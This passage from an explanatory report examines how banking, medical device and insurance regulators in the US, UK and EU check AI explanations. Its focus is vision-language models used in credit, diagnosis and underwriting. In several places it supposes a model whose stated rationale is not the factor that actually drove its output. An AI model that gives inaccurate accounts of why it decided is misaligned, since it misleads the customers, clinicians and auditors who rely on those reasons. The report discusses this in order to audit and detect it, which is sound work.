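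The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) has a different purpose from Regulation B. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from models, and recommends that banks compare a model's outputs with what later happened, which for a loan means whether the borrower repaid. This is a good test of whether a model predicts well, but it doesn't test the reasons given for its outputs. The guidance mentions "interpretability measures" only as one option for assessing a model's design when its theory is hard to evaluate. A bank could therefore follow all of the guidance for an ordinary credit model without establishing that its refusal letters are accurate.

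This guidance doesn't cover VLMs. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the right controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover, including VLMs.

The exclusion is less clear-cut when a VLM feeds another model. Suppose the VLM rates the van's condition from one to five, and a traditional scorecard uses the rating. The guidance covers the scorecard and treats the quality of a model's inputs as a source of risk. To validate the scorecard properly, a bank would have to ask where the ratings came from and therefore examine the VLM.

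Banks can also depart from SR 26-2 without breaking any rule. The agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance, and they expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or a violation of law. Inaccurate refusal letters violate Regulation B, so an examiner who finds them has grounds to act even though the guidance doesn't cover the model that wrote them.

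Banks have been waiting for more specific guidance. The OCC announced the new guidance in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) and said there that the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI, "in the near future". In May, the law firm Goodwin still described the request as forthcoming in *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). In July, the consulting firm CRA described it as still planned in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). There was no sign of it by early December.

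### What examiners can ask about a VLM

The nearest thing to supervisory guidance on VLMs is a framework the OCC published for its examiners on 4 November 2026. The bulletin is titled *Super Intelligence* (2026) because, following an executive order, the OCC now uses that term for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence. In the framework, the OCC (2026) includes credit decisions among the uses examiners may look at, and notes that the document applies more to generative and agentic systems because SR 26-2 covers the others.

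Under the OCC's framework, a bank may consider explainability when it decides how risky a use is, according to a summary in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The technology does not change the bank's legal obligations, but its opacity can make an outcome harder to explain. The OCC also suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation. An examiner could reasonably cite these points when asking a bank how it knows that the reasons in its refusal letters are accurate.

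*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations for banks, and that banks need not use it to assess themselves. If the bank had no good answer, it would therefore not fail any standard in the framework, and the examiner would have to turn to Regulation B again.

By June 2026, regulators had begun to ask about AI in routine bank examinations, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state supervisors published questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), so these questions could reach more institutions than the OCC's framework does.

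Many banks will license a VLM from a vendor, and the vendor may hold the information needed to audit it. SR 26-2 acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but still recommends that banks understand and validate what they buy. That advice doesn't formally cover generative models. Separate proposed guidance on vendors could fill part of the gap, but it is not final. The agencies extended the comment deadline in November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

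### Supervisors elsewhere

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has not excluded generative AI from its guidance on models. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, defines a model broadly enough to include qualitative inputs and outputs, so the definition would cover a VLM that turns a photograph into a written recommendation. SR 26-2, by contrast, defines a model as producing "quantitative estimates". The PRA's statement also suggests that banks consider a model's explainability and its use of unstructured data, such as images, when they rate its complexity. It applies only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed similarly broad guidelines in November 2025, which cover generative AI and AI agents.

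*Managing explanations*, a 2025 Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, warns that existing techniques for explaining AI models can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. It suggests that supervisors could let a bank use a complex model it can't fully explain if the model performs better and the bank has adequate safeguards. This may be reasonable for a model that helps a bank manage its own risks, but it would not help a US lender with its refusal letters, because Regulation B requires accurate reasons however well the model predicts.

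### Flexible guidance and its critics

The banking industry wants supervisors to leave room for judgement. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) asked the federal government for a "risk-based and innovation-centric approach" to models and vendors. It also wanted banks to be able to share supervisory information with their vendors so that they could answer examiners' questions fully, which would help when an examiner asks about a VLM that the bank didn't build. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an American Banker opinion article defending SR 26-2, argues that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework. It also points out that the old guidance was designed to protect banks from bad models, while the new guidance takes into account the risk of not using good ones.

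Critics reply that the agencies have exempted the systems that most need attention. RealClearMarkets' opinion piece *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) objects that the agencies left out generative AI just as banks were building AI into lending decisions, and that they promised further work without a timetable. Better Markets wants the agencies to reverse the exclusion. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

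Supervisors can specify what tests of a VLM should establish without prescribing how to run them. The industry is right that detailed rules about testing methods would soon be out of date. Regulation B lets lenders choose among methods for identifying the reasons for a refusal but requires the reasons to be accurate. Supervisors could treat generative models the same way, expecting a bank to have evidence that its stated reasons are accurate but letting it choose the tests.

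Better Markets has also criticised the OCC's framework for failing to deal with models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group called for a guaranteed explanation whenever a lender uses AI to refuse credit, and for independent audits of lending models. The guarantee would add fairly little, because refused applicants are already entitled to accurate reasons. The audits would add more, because the man with the van can't rerun the lender's model on another photograph, so he can't discover that his letter gives the wrong reason.

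## Medicine: device review and the clinician's ability to check

A doctor who receives a recommendation from a VLM can usually look at the same scan as the model, which helps her check the recommendation. US law exempts some medical software from device regulation partly because clinicians can check what it recommends. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyzes medical images, so a VLM that reads scans is a medical device however well it explains its answers. Its maker must show that it performs well, but regulators focus much less on whether its explanations are faithful.

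### Four conditions for an exemption

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some "clinical decision support" software from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The guidance is not binding, but the four criteria are in the statute, and software must meet all of them to be exempt:

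1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional.
4. Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

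A VLM that reads scans fails Criterion 1 because it analyses medical images, so it counts as a device. The FDA counts X-rays, CT scans, pathology slides and dermatology photographs as medical images. It also counts pictures taken for another reason once software analyses them for a medical purpose, such as a holiday photo that an app examines for skin cancer.

One of the FDA's examples shows that software can be a device even if it explains its output well. The software analyses an abnormality in an image and gives a prioritised list of possible diagnoses. The FDA says it fails criteria 1 and 2. Readers are supposed to assume that each example meets any criterion the FDA doesn't mention, so this software is a device even though it lets clinicians review the basis for its list.

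There is a good reason to treat images differently. Suppose a VLM reads a CT scan, recommends a biopsy and writes "nodule with a spiky edge". The radiologist can see the nodule and its edge and decide for herself whether the patient needs a biopsy, but she can't see whether the edge led to the recommendation. That may not matter for this patient. But if the model was reacting to a label that the hospital puts on scans of patients it already suspects of having cancer, the model may miss an identical nodule in the next patient, whose scan has no label.

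### What criterion 4 asks of text-only tools

Software that works only from text can pass criterion 1, and whether it is a device may then depend on the quality of its explanation. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling (the instructions and other material supplied with it) describe the intended users and patients, the inputs, how the developer built and validated the algorithm, and the data used. The output should also give the clinician relevant facts about the patient and point out anything missing or unexpected in the input.

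For example, a tool that lists treatments for kidney failure passes because it names the guidelines it follows, describes how the patient's details match their criteria and indicates any missing records. A tool that uses the radiologist's report and the patient's record to suggest follow-up after a mammogram fails because it doesn't adequately disclose which information it considered, gives too little detail about its training and validation data, and offers nothing to help the clinician "understand the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

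That last requirement is the closest the guidance comes to calling for a faithful explanation of a single answer. But the "basis" for a recommendation could mean either the medical grounds that justify it or whatever caused the software to produce it. For the kidney tool these are the same, because the software applies the guidelines step by step. A language model, however, could cite the right guideline and quote the right test result even though something else in the record had determined its answer. The clinician could then review the medical grounds without learning what caused the answer.

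The phrase "variables that influenced" favours the causal reading, as does the FDA's advice to make clear how the software applied its logic to the patient. But the FDA does not tell developers in the guidance to test whether the variables they display are the ones that influenced the output. The only test it suggests for criterion 4 is usability testing, which can show whether clinicians understand an explanation but not whether the explanation is true.

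The FDA has also relaxed what it expects developers to disclose. Gonzalez and Newberger, two lawyers, say in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the 2022 guidance seemed to demand disclosures that were virtually impossible to make. In the new version, the FDA accepts a summary of the general approach and warns against information overload. This is sensible for a busy clinician, but an auditor would need far more detail.

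Criterion 4 also depends on whether clinicians really check. The FDA excludes software for urgent decisions because there is too little time for a review and people under pressure are more prone to automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's suggestions. The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that the FDA supports this concern with a single article from 2004. That is thin support, but *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) provides better evidence. In that study, 27 radiologists graded mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced group's accuracy fell from about 80 percent to about 20 percent, and even the most experienced group got fewer than half of those cases right. The radiologists could check each suggestion against the images, but that was not enough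 to prevent these errors.

### Language models that work from written findings

Under the 2026 guidance, language models can draft some radiology summaries without the FDA enforcing device requirements. The guidance describes software that drafts a summary for the patient's report from a radiologist's written findings, including a specific diagnostic recommendation, for a professional to revise and finalise. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. If the software also analyses the image to produce the findings, the FDA will regulate it.

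In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute says the FDA would have regulated the text-only version under the 2022 guidance. He says the change "opens the door for many LLM use cases", but he expects little effect on tools that analyse images directly.

| Software | Likely position under the 2026 guidance |
|---|---|
| A VLM reads a mammogram and lists possible diagnoses | Device (criterion 1) |
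| A language model reads the radiologist's findings and lists follow-up options, with enough information to review their basis | Exempt, if it meets all four criteria |
| A language model reads the findings and gives the only clinically appropriate diagnosis | The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements |
| A language model reads the findings but doesn't disclose the key variables behind its suggestions | Device (criterion 4) |
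| A language model reads a stroke patient's report and indicates whether to transfer the patient urgently | Device (criteria 3 and 4) |
| A language model gives its recommendations to the patient | Device (criterion 3) |

Software in the third row has less protection than an exemption would give it. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA still thinks software giving a single recommendation fails criterion 3. The agency has chosen not to regulate some of this software, and could reverse that decision. The law firm Covington adds that the guidance does not define when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate" or explain how generative AI could meet the criteria. The guidance mentions AI only as one of several methods a developer might use.

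The opening also depends on who wrote the findings. Suppose a hospital uses one model to draft findings from a scan and another to turn them into a diagnosis. The second model never receives the image, but the product as a whole analyses it, and the first model is clearly a device. If the radiologist approves the draft in a few seconds, the findings she signs are mostly the first model's. An auditor should therefore ask for the draft findings as well as the signed ones, to see how often she changes them. If she almost never does, the second model is in effect working from the first model's reading of the scan.

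### What a device maker must show

Before selling a device that needs FDA review, the maker must give the agency evidence that the device is safe and effective, usually by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For software that helps radiologists detect and diagnose disease, the federal classification rule (21 CFR 892.2090) requires the maker to describe the algorithm, including its inputs, outputs and limitations, and to test it under a protocol fixed in advance. The tests must measure how well the software performs alone and whether it improves its users' performance. The labelling must summarise the results and describe situations in which the device may fail. A VLM that writes whole reports might need its own classification, but this rule is a reasonable guide to what the FDA would want.

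Nothing in that list requires the maker to explain why the device gave a particular answer for a particular patient. The FDA came closer in its nonbinding January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It warned that explanation tools can mislead users unless makers design and validate them well, and it recommended testing them.

A maker's claims about its device can also create a duty. Under US law a device is misbranded if its labelling is false or misleading in any particular. A maker promises very little by saying that its VLM "provides a written rationale", but if it says that the rationale "shows why the model reached its conclusion", it has made a factual claim about what caused the conclusion, and an auditor can ask for the evidence.

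The European Union's device regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in a class that a notified body must assess. The maker must submit a clinical evaluation and technical documentation, and the device's instructions must cover performance, limitations and remaining risks. Article 7 bans misleading claims about what a device does. The regulation doesn't require a faithful explanation of each output either. The AI Act's duty to make output interpretable will apply to these devices only from August 2028, and perhaps in reduced form.

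A 2024 US federal rule also required developers of certified health record software to give hospitals and other users access to 31 "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supply, starting in January 2025. The attributes include a tool's purpose, its input features, how the developer validated it and how well it performs. In December 2025 the federal health technology office proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider deregulation, so an auditor should check which version of the rule was in force when the hospital used the tool. Hospitals would lose some useful information, but the attributes describe the model only in general. A doctor could learn from them that a model uses age and blood pressure, but not whether either affected its answer about her patient.

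### Should regulators ask for explanations at all?

Some critics think device law is right to concentrate on performance. London (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that doctors prescribed aspirin for about a century without understanding how it worked, and still don't fully understand how lithium works. Medicine has also produced many convincing theories about treatments that turned out not to help. London concludes that regulators should insist on evidence that a system is accurate and reliable for a defined task, and should not sacrifice accuracy to get an explanation.

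Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) add, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care*, that the available explanations don't do what people want from them. A heat map doesn't show which feature of the marked area mattered, so doctors tend to assume it was the one they would have used, and are reassured. They recommend thorough validation on both the developer's own data and data from elsewhere, and warn against making explanations a condition of clinical use.

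The best reply is that validation can miss a mistake when the test data contain the same misleading pattern as the training data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model learned that asthma lowered the risk. This was true in the data, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Using the model to send such patients home could have killed them, yet it would have scored well on records from other hospitals that treated asthma in the same way. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the model's rules.

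London could answer that a proper trial, in which doctors acted on the predictions, would have exposed the danger. It would have, but some patients might have been harmed first. The example also doesn't show that a VLM's written reasons would reveal such a danger. The rule about asthma was part of the model's calculation, whereas a VLM's rationale is text it generates in addition to its answer. A VLM that had learned the same pattern might well have written "young patient, stable vital signs" and left out the asthma.

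Other replies concern responsibility. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2022), in *Machine learning in medicine*, argue that courts judge negligence by looking at a clinician's reasoning, which becomes difficult when an opaque model has in effect made the decision. They also think explainable models make bias easier to find. These are good reasons to want faithful explanations, but they don't show that current models can supply them. An unfaithful explanation would make both problems worse, because a court or an auditor would be examining the wrong reason.

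The comparison with drugs also fails when a VLM explains its answers, because aspirin does not give doctors a new and persuasive reason for each patient. Doctors may act on the reasons a product displays, so those reasons are part of what the product does and can cause harm if they are wrong. A regulator could accept London's case against requiring explanations and still require makers to validate any explanations they choose to provide.

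### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is testing a form of oversight that relies almost entirely on checking answers. Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 5 October 2026) reports that the state has allowed software from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. The one-year pilot covers adults with mild to moderate acne, and the software may prescribe only certain treatments applied to the skin.

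Patients using the system take a "five-angle face scan", according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the software analyses the photographs, maps the skin and generates a treatment recommendation. Because it analyses these images, the software fails criterion 1, whether or not it is a VLM. Once it starts issuing prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval, it will also be doing more than making recommendations to a professional. It appears to be a device under the FDA's interpretation.

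Utah cannot waive federal device law. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla responsible for any federal permits it needs and states that the agreement is not an endorsement. The state's application form, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, lists FDA clearance and testing before release as examples of evidence that a product works. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in Utah's earlier pilot for renewing prescriptions. But renewing a doctor's prescription is a different task from diagnosing a skin condition from photographs.

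The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the stages. In the first, two physicians must independently approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. ABC News reports that this stage covers the first 100 patients. In the second, which includes up to 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, physicians review at least 10 percent of cases each month, plus every case with an adverse event or clinical disagreement. To advance, the software must agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time and must never miss a "hard stop", such as pregnancy or being under 18.

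These are serious safeguards for a low-risk treatment, but a 10 percent sample can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose the software writes 300 prescriptions in a month and six are wrong for the same reason. If none of the six leads to a complaint or side effect, the chance that a random sample of 30 contains none of them is

$$\frac{\binom{294}{30}}{\binom{300}{30}}\approx 0.53$$

So physicians would see no sign of the fault in about half of such months.

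A larger problem is that the software could meet the agreement target while often disagreeing with physicians about patients with darker skin. Suppose it judges acne mainly by redness, which is harder to see on dark skin. If it agrees with physicians in 99 percent of cases for the nine-tenths of patients with lighter skin, and in only 60 percent for the rest, its overall rate is 95.1 percent and it passes. Reporting agreement by skin tone would reveal the gap, but someone has to think of doing it. A faithful account of what drives the software's recommendations would strongly suggest that check. The physicians should also record their own choice before they see the software's, because otherwise some of the agreement may be due to automation bias.

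The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that independent auditing firms and academic organisations will review de-identified decision logs and stress-test the software's guardrails. It also acknowledges that the Utah Medical Board has raised concerns about the supervision of the office's prescribing pilots.

De-identification could limit what these auditors can learn. One standard method under US health privacy rules requires removing full-face photographs, which are this system's main evidence. With only the remaining data, auditors could check whether a prescription fitted the severity grade the software recorded. To find out what in the photograph produced the grade, they would need images they were allowed to edit and a way to run the model on them.

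## Insurance: examiners' questions and vendors' models

State insurance examiners in the United States have much of the access that the auditors of Utah's acne pilot may lack. They can demand the original photographs, the model's recorded outputs and the letters sent to customers. But few insurance rules require them to check whether the reason in a letter is the one that affected the decision. Most of the new AI rules concern how an insurer manages its models.

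### What state law requires of a reason

US states regulate most insurance and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC writes model laws, which take effect only where a legislature passes them, often with changes. Its model act on claims makes it an unfair practice to deny a claim without promptly giving a "reasonable and accurate explanation" of the basis for the denial. As in US credit law, the word "accurate" seems to rule out a reason that merely sounds right. Some states have weaker wording. California, for example, requires a reasonable explanation that relates the denial to the policy and to the facts or the law. An insurer might satisfy that by citing a valid exclusion, even if something else led its model to recommend denial.

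One wrong letter usually doesn't violate the model act. For a violation, the insurer must have acted flagrantly and in conscious disregard of the law, or often enough to indicate a general business practice. An insurer that uses a vision-language model can easily meet the second condition, because a model that reacts to a date stamp in one file will probably do so in every file that has one.

Dropping a customer is an underwriting decision, so the act on claims doesn't cover it. But California and some other states require insurers to give specific reasons for adverse underwriting decisions, either in the notice or on request. If the customer with the roof lives in one of these states, the insurer could argue that it was entitled to drop her because its guidelines exclude roofs with missing shingles and hers is missing some. This may well justify the non-renewal, but it doesn't show that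 the insurer dropped her because of the shingles.

An examiner who only compares decisions with the insurer's guidelines would probably accept that argument. But state laws also prohibit insurers from discriminating unfairly between similar risks. If a date stamp caused the recommendation, the insurer has probably renewed other customers whose roofs had just as many missing shingles. An examiner can look for those customers in the files without running the model. Other differences between the roofs might explain the different outcomes, so finding such a customer would justify further investigation but wouldn't by itself establish unfair discrimination.

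The NAIC's model law on examinations gives examiners free access to an insurer's records, including computer records. It also lets the state's insurance commissioner hire outside specialists at the insurer's expense. But these powers apply mainly to the insurer, and the insurer in the roof case licensed its model from a vendor.

### The model bulletin and the right to audit a vendor

In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, and about half the states had issued a version of it by 2025. The bulletin explains how regulators apply existing law. They expect each insurer to have a written programme for managing AI, with stricter controls where a system could do more harm to consumers.

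The programme should include an inventory of predictive models, detailed documentation of how the insurer developed and uses them, and assessments of qualities such as interpretability and reproducibility. The insurer should validate its models, for example by testing them on new data or comparing their outputs with expert judgement. It should also have a procedure for telling consumers that it uses AI. An insurer could do all this for the roof model, validating it by showing that its recommendations match those of experienced inspectors, and still have no evidence about the model's reasons for them.

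For vendors' models, the bulletin recommends contract terms that let the insurer audit the vendor or receive reports from a qualified auditor, and that require the vendor to cooperate when a regulator investigates. The recommendation applies only "where appropriate and available", so if a large vendor refuses these terms, the insurer can say that they weren't available. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a rating agency for insurers, told regulators in August 2026 that rights to test a vendor's system and to hear about important updates can be much harder to obtain than other controls. The minutes are in the NAIC's meeting papers, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026).

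An auditor should read the audit clause closely, because a report on the vendor's data security would satisfy many such clauses without showing anything about rationales. To test the rationale "missing shingles", the insurer needs permission to run edited photographs through the version of the model that made the recommendation, with the original prompt and settings. The vendor must therefore keep old versions, or at least warn the insurer before retiring one. An insurer that signs without these terms may be unable to tell an examiner why its own system dropped a customer.

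The NAIC has been working on a separate framework for companies that supply data and models to insurers, and Silverstein (2026) reports that a working group discussed revisions to it in March. The proposal includes a registry of vendors, but the law firm Alston & Bird notes that it would not license vendors or relieve insurers of their duty to oversee them. The registry could still help if registered vendors had to answer examiners' questions directly.

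### The AI Risk Evaluation Supplement

The NAIC has also written a set of questions for examiners to send to insurers. In the summer of 2026, the working group renamed it from the AI Systems Evaluation Tool to the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that the new name is meant to reduce confusion about the supplement's purpose, since it is not a certification, a rating or a law. Examiners can use it when they review an insurer's finances or how it treats customers, and they may change the questions.

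Version 5.0, which the working group released for comment around the start of September 2026, has four exhibits.

| Exhibit | What the insurer provides | Could it expose a false reason? |
|---|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems and models in each area of the business, their uses and, on request, an inventory | No, but it shows that a model was involved |
| B | Its AI programme, including oversight, testing and vendors | Only if the examiner asks for the evidence behind the policy |
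| C | Details of each high-risk model, including its version, limitations, testing and vendor | Not directly, but it identifies the model to test |
| D | The types and sources of data behind a model | Sometimes, if the reason cites data the model never uses |

Exhibit B contains the only question about explanations. The insurer must discuss how it "ensures explainability and transparency" in models that recommend or make decisions. NAIC staff list this question as new in their summary of the changes, the *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*. The home insurer could truthfully answer that its VLM writes a reason for every recommendation and that an employee reads it, but this wouldn't be evidence that the reasons are faithful. The question also comes under a heading about "material" systems, and the draft defines materiality as a dollar amount that would influence an examiner's view of the insurer's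 finances. The financial effect of wrong reasons in a few thousand letters might never reach that amount.

In Exhibit C, the insurer describes how it tests a model's outputs for accuracy, unfair discrimination and changes over time, and gives the date of the last test. The exhibit has no field for tests of the model's explanations. It does include the model's version number, which an examiner can compare with the version in the customer's file. Exhibit C covers only high-risk models, and the insurer sets the criteria for high risk, so the roof model might not appear there. An examiner should therefore ask for the full inventory from Exhibit A first.

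Examiners could use Exhibit D to catch some false reasons from the paperwork alone. It has separate rows for aerial imagery, image analysis, crime statistics, weather and about twenty other types of data. If an insurer blamed the area's hail record in a letter but listed no weather data in the exhibit, the examiner would have good grounds to doubt the letter. The exhibit wouldn't show that a model had relied on a photograph's date stamp, because the whole photograph falls under "aerial imagery" or "image/video analysis", whichever part of it the model used.

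None of the exhibits would reveal that "missing shingles" was the wrong reason. Exhibits A, C and D would help an examiner decide which model to test, and most of Exhibit B records the insurer's policies. States can add questions, which may be the supplement's most useful feature. An examiner could ask for the photograph, prompt, output and letter from each of twenty recent non-renewals, and for any test showing that the stated defect had affected the recommendation.

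### The pilot and the insurers' objections

Twelve states tried out the supplement: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. The pilot began in March 2026 and was due to run through September, although the NAIC warned that some states might finish later. Some states added the questions to examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire. In an article on Mondaq, a law firm advised insurers to treat a request to take part as an early examination, because their answers could influence what regulators looked at next.

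*NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton) reports that insurers' trade groups criticised the project heavily before it began. The American Council of Life Insurers wanted to exclude algorithms that don't make decisions on their own. According to minutes published by the NAIC (2026), regulators refused because such systems still influence decisions. They were right to refuse, because the exclusion would have removed many of the systems whose explanations most need checking. The roof model only makes recommendations, and so would most VLMs in underwriting. The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR creates the same gap.

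Version 5.0 still leaves a smaller gap of this kind. It counts a model as having direct consumer impact if it makes or suggests a decision, but not if it only "supports" a person with information. An insurer could prompt its VLM to describe the roof and leave the recommendation to an employee. If that employee dropped every customer whose roof the model called "poor", the model's description would in practice determine who lost coverage.

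Other objections had more success. In an early draft, the NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), staff limited the questions about vendors to "material" systems at an industry group's suggestion. One comment letter to the NAIC proposed leaving the types of data in Exhibit D to a privacy working group. Fortunately, the exhibit was kept, as it is the only one that might contradict a written reason. Insurers fairly complain about answering the same questions in several states, and the draft lets regulators accept answers an insurer has already given elsewhere.

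Imsirovic's experience suggests why regulators want written answers. When he asks insurers how they govern AI, they most consistently reply that a human is in the loop, but he has seen little documentation of their procedures. He thinks an insurer should be able to show a case in which a person challenged a model's result, changed it or stopped the process. For the roof model, an examiner could ask how often employees reject the recommendation and whether they ever accept it but correct the reason.

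The working group planned a second round of comments in October and a vote on the final version at the NAIC's autumn meeting in November. In early December it was still unclear whether the group had adopted the supplement there, so an auditor should check for a version later than 5.0. Individual states are going further. Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reports that the proposal would also require insurers to have ways to halt unauthorised actions by AI. California's insurance department has asked insurers about their use of AI and plans a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

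### More specific rules in New York, Colorado and California

New York's Department of Financial Services expects the most detailed reasons from insurers. Its Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 (2024) covers AI and outside consumer data in underwriting and pricing, but not in claims. When an insurer refuses or limits coverage, the department expects it to give details of all the information it based the decision on, and the specific source of that information. Regulation B is less demanding, since it lets lenders leave out minor reasons. An insurer also can't excuse a vague reason by saying that its vendor's algorithm is proprietary. In the letter, the department is interpreting existing law, and it warns that inadequate disclosure may be an unfair trade practice.

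The department also expects insurers to be able to explain the logical relationship between each variable and the customer's risk. This is a sensible check on a traditional model, because a variable with no believable connection to risk may be a proxy for something else. But it is a poor check on a VLM's rationale, because a detail such as missing shingles is obviously connected to the risk of a leak whether or not the model used it to reach its answer.

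Colorado's binding Regulation 10-1-1 requires insurers that use outside consumer data, or models built on such data, to keep a version-controlled inventory of them, document their tests for unfair discrimination and oversee their vendors. When handling complaints, insurers must also give consumers the information they need to take meaningful action after an adverse decision. A false reason would defeat that purpose, because a customer might spend money fixing something that had made no difference. The regulation first applied to life insurers. Colorado extended it to private car and health insurers in October 2025, but it still did not cover home insurers.

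Since January 2025, California's Senate Bill 1120 has applied to AI that health plans and insurers use to review whether treatment is medically necessary. Only a physician or another qualified professional may deny care on those grounds, and regulators may inspect the AI tool for audits. The tool must base its determination on the patient's own history and circumstances, not solely on group data. Because this requirement concerns what causes the tool's output, an auditor could test it by changing the relevant facts in a patient's record and seeing whether the output changes. Connecticut has introduced rules on AI for two state health plans with more than 270,000 members (Udoma, 2026, *CT regulates the use of AI in state health plans*).

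### EIOPA's opinion

The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, published an opinion on AI governance in August 2025. The opinion, addressed to national supervisors, explains how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that are not high-risk under the AI Act. It therefore covers home insurance and most claims handling.

EIOPA pays more attention to explanations than the NAIC does. It says insurers should be able to explain a system's outcomes meaningfully, in plain language for customers and in more technical detail for supervisors and auditors. Insurers remain responsible for systems they buy. If a vendor withholds information to protect its intellectual property, the insurer should seek other assurance, such as contract terms, audits or its own testing.

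But EIOPA also accepts that insurers can't fully explain some complex models, and it lets them compensate with other safeguards, including human oversight. This approach is reasonable if the aim is to prevent bad decisions, but those safeguards don't correct a false explanation or satisfy the GDPR where Article 22 applies.

### Photographs of homes and videos of customers

Insurers have used models to analyse images for years. Companies such as Cape Analytics analyse aerial photographs and sell insurers ratings of a roof's condition. Such a system typically produces a score without a written reason, so someone at the insurer has to write the explanation for the customer. A VLM can produce both the score and the explanation, which saves work but removes a point at which a person might notice a problem.

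State rules determine what an insurer must tell a homeowner when it drops her policy because of a photograph. Since January 2026, Texas insurers that cancel or decline to renew a policy have had to give their reasons in writing, even if the customer doesn't ask. They must identify the precise circumstance or risk factor and the source of the information. For a decision based on a roof photograph, the source would be that photograph. Several state insurance departments have also issued guidance on aerial photographs, which generally warns insurers against relying on old or unclear pictures and encourages them to let homeowners correct any problem with the property.

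Seeing the photograph helps the customer more than any description of it. She can check whether it shows her house, when it was taken and whether the shingles are really missing. In April 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported on a woman in northern California whose insurer had dropped her because of aerial photographs of her roof and refused to let her see them. An inspector she hired estimated that the roof would last another ten years, but the insurer didn't reverse its decision. It isn't clear from the report whether a model or a person had judged the roof. The woman couldn't have found out from what she received, and even the photographs would have shown her only whether the defect was real.

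The insurer Lemonade is a clearer example of using an image model in claims, because it publicly described what it did. Customers explain what happened in a video recorded on their phones. In May 2021 Lemonade wrote on Twitter that its AI analysed these videos for signs of fraud and could detect "non-verbal cues" that other insurers missed. After an outcry, it deleted the posts and said the phrase had been a poor description of facial recognition, which it used to flag claims by the same person under different identities. It said that human investigators reviewed the flagged claims and that it did not let AI reject claims automatically.

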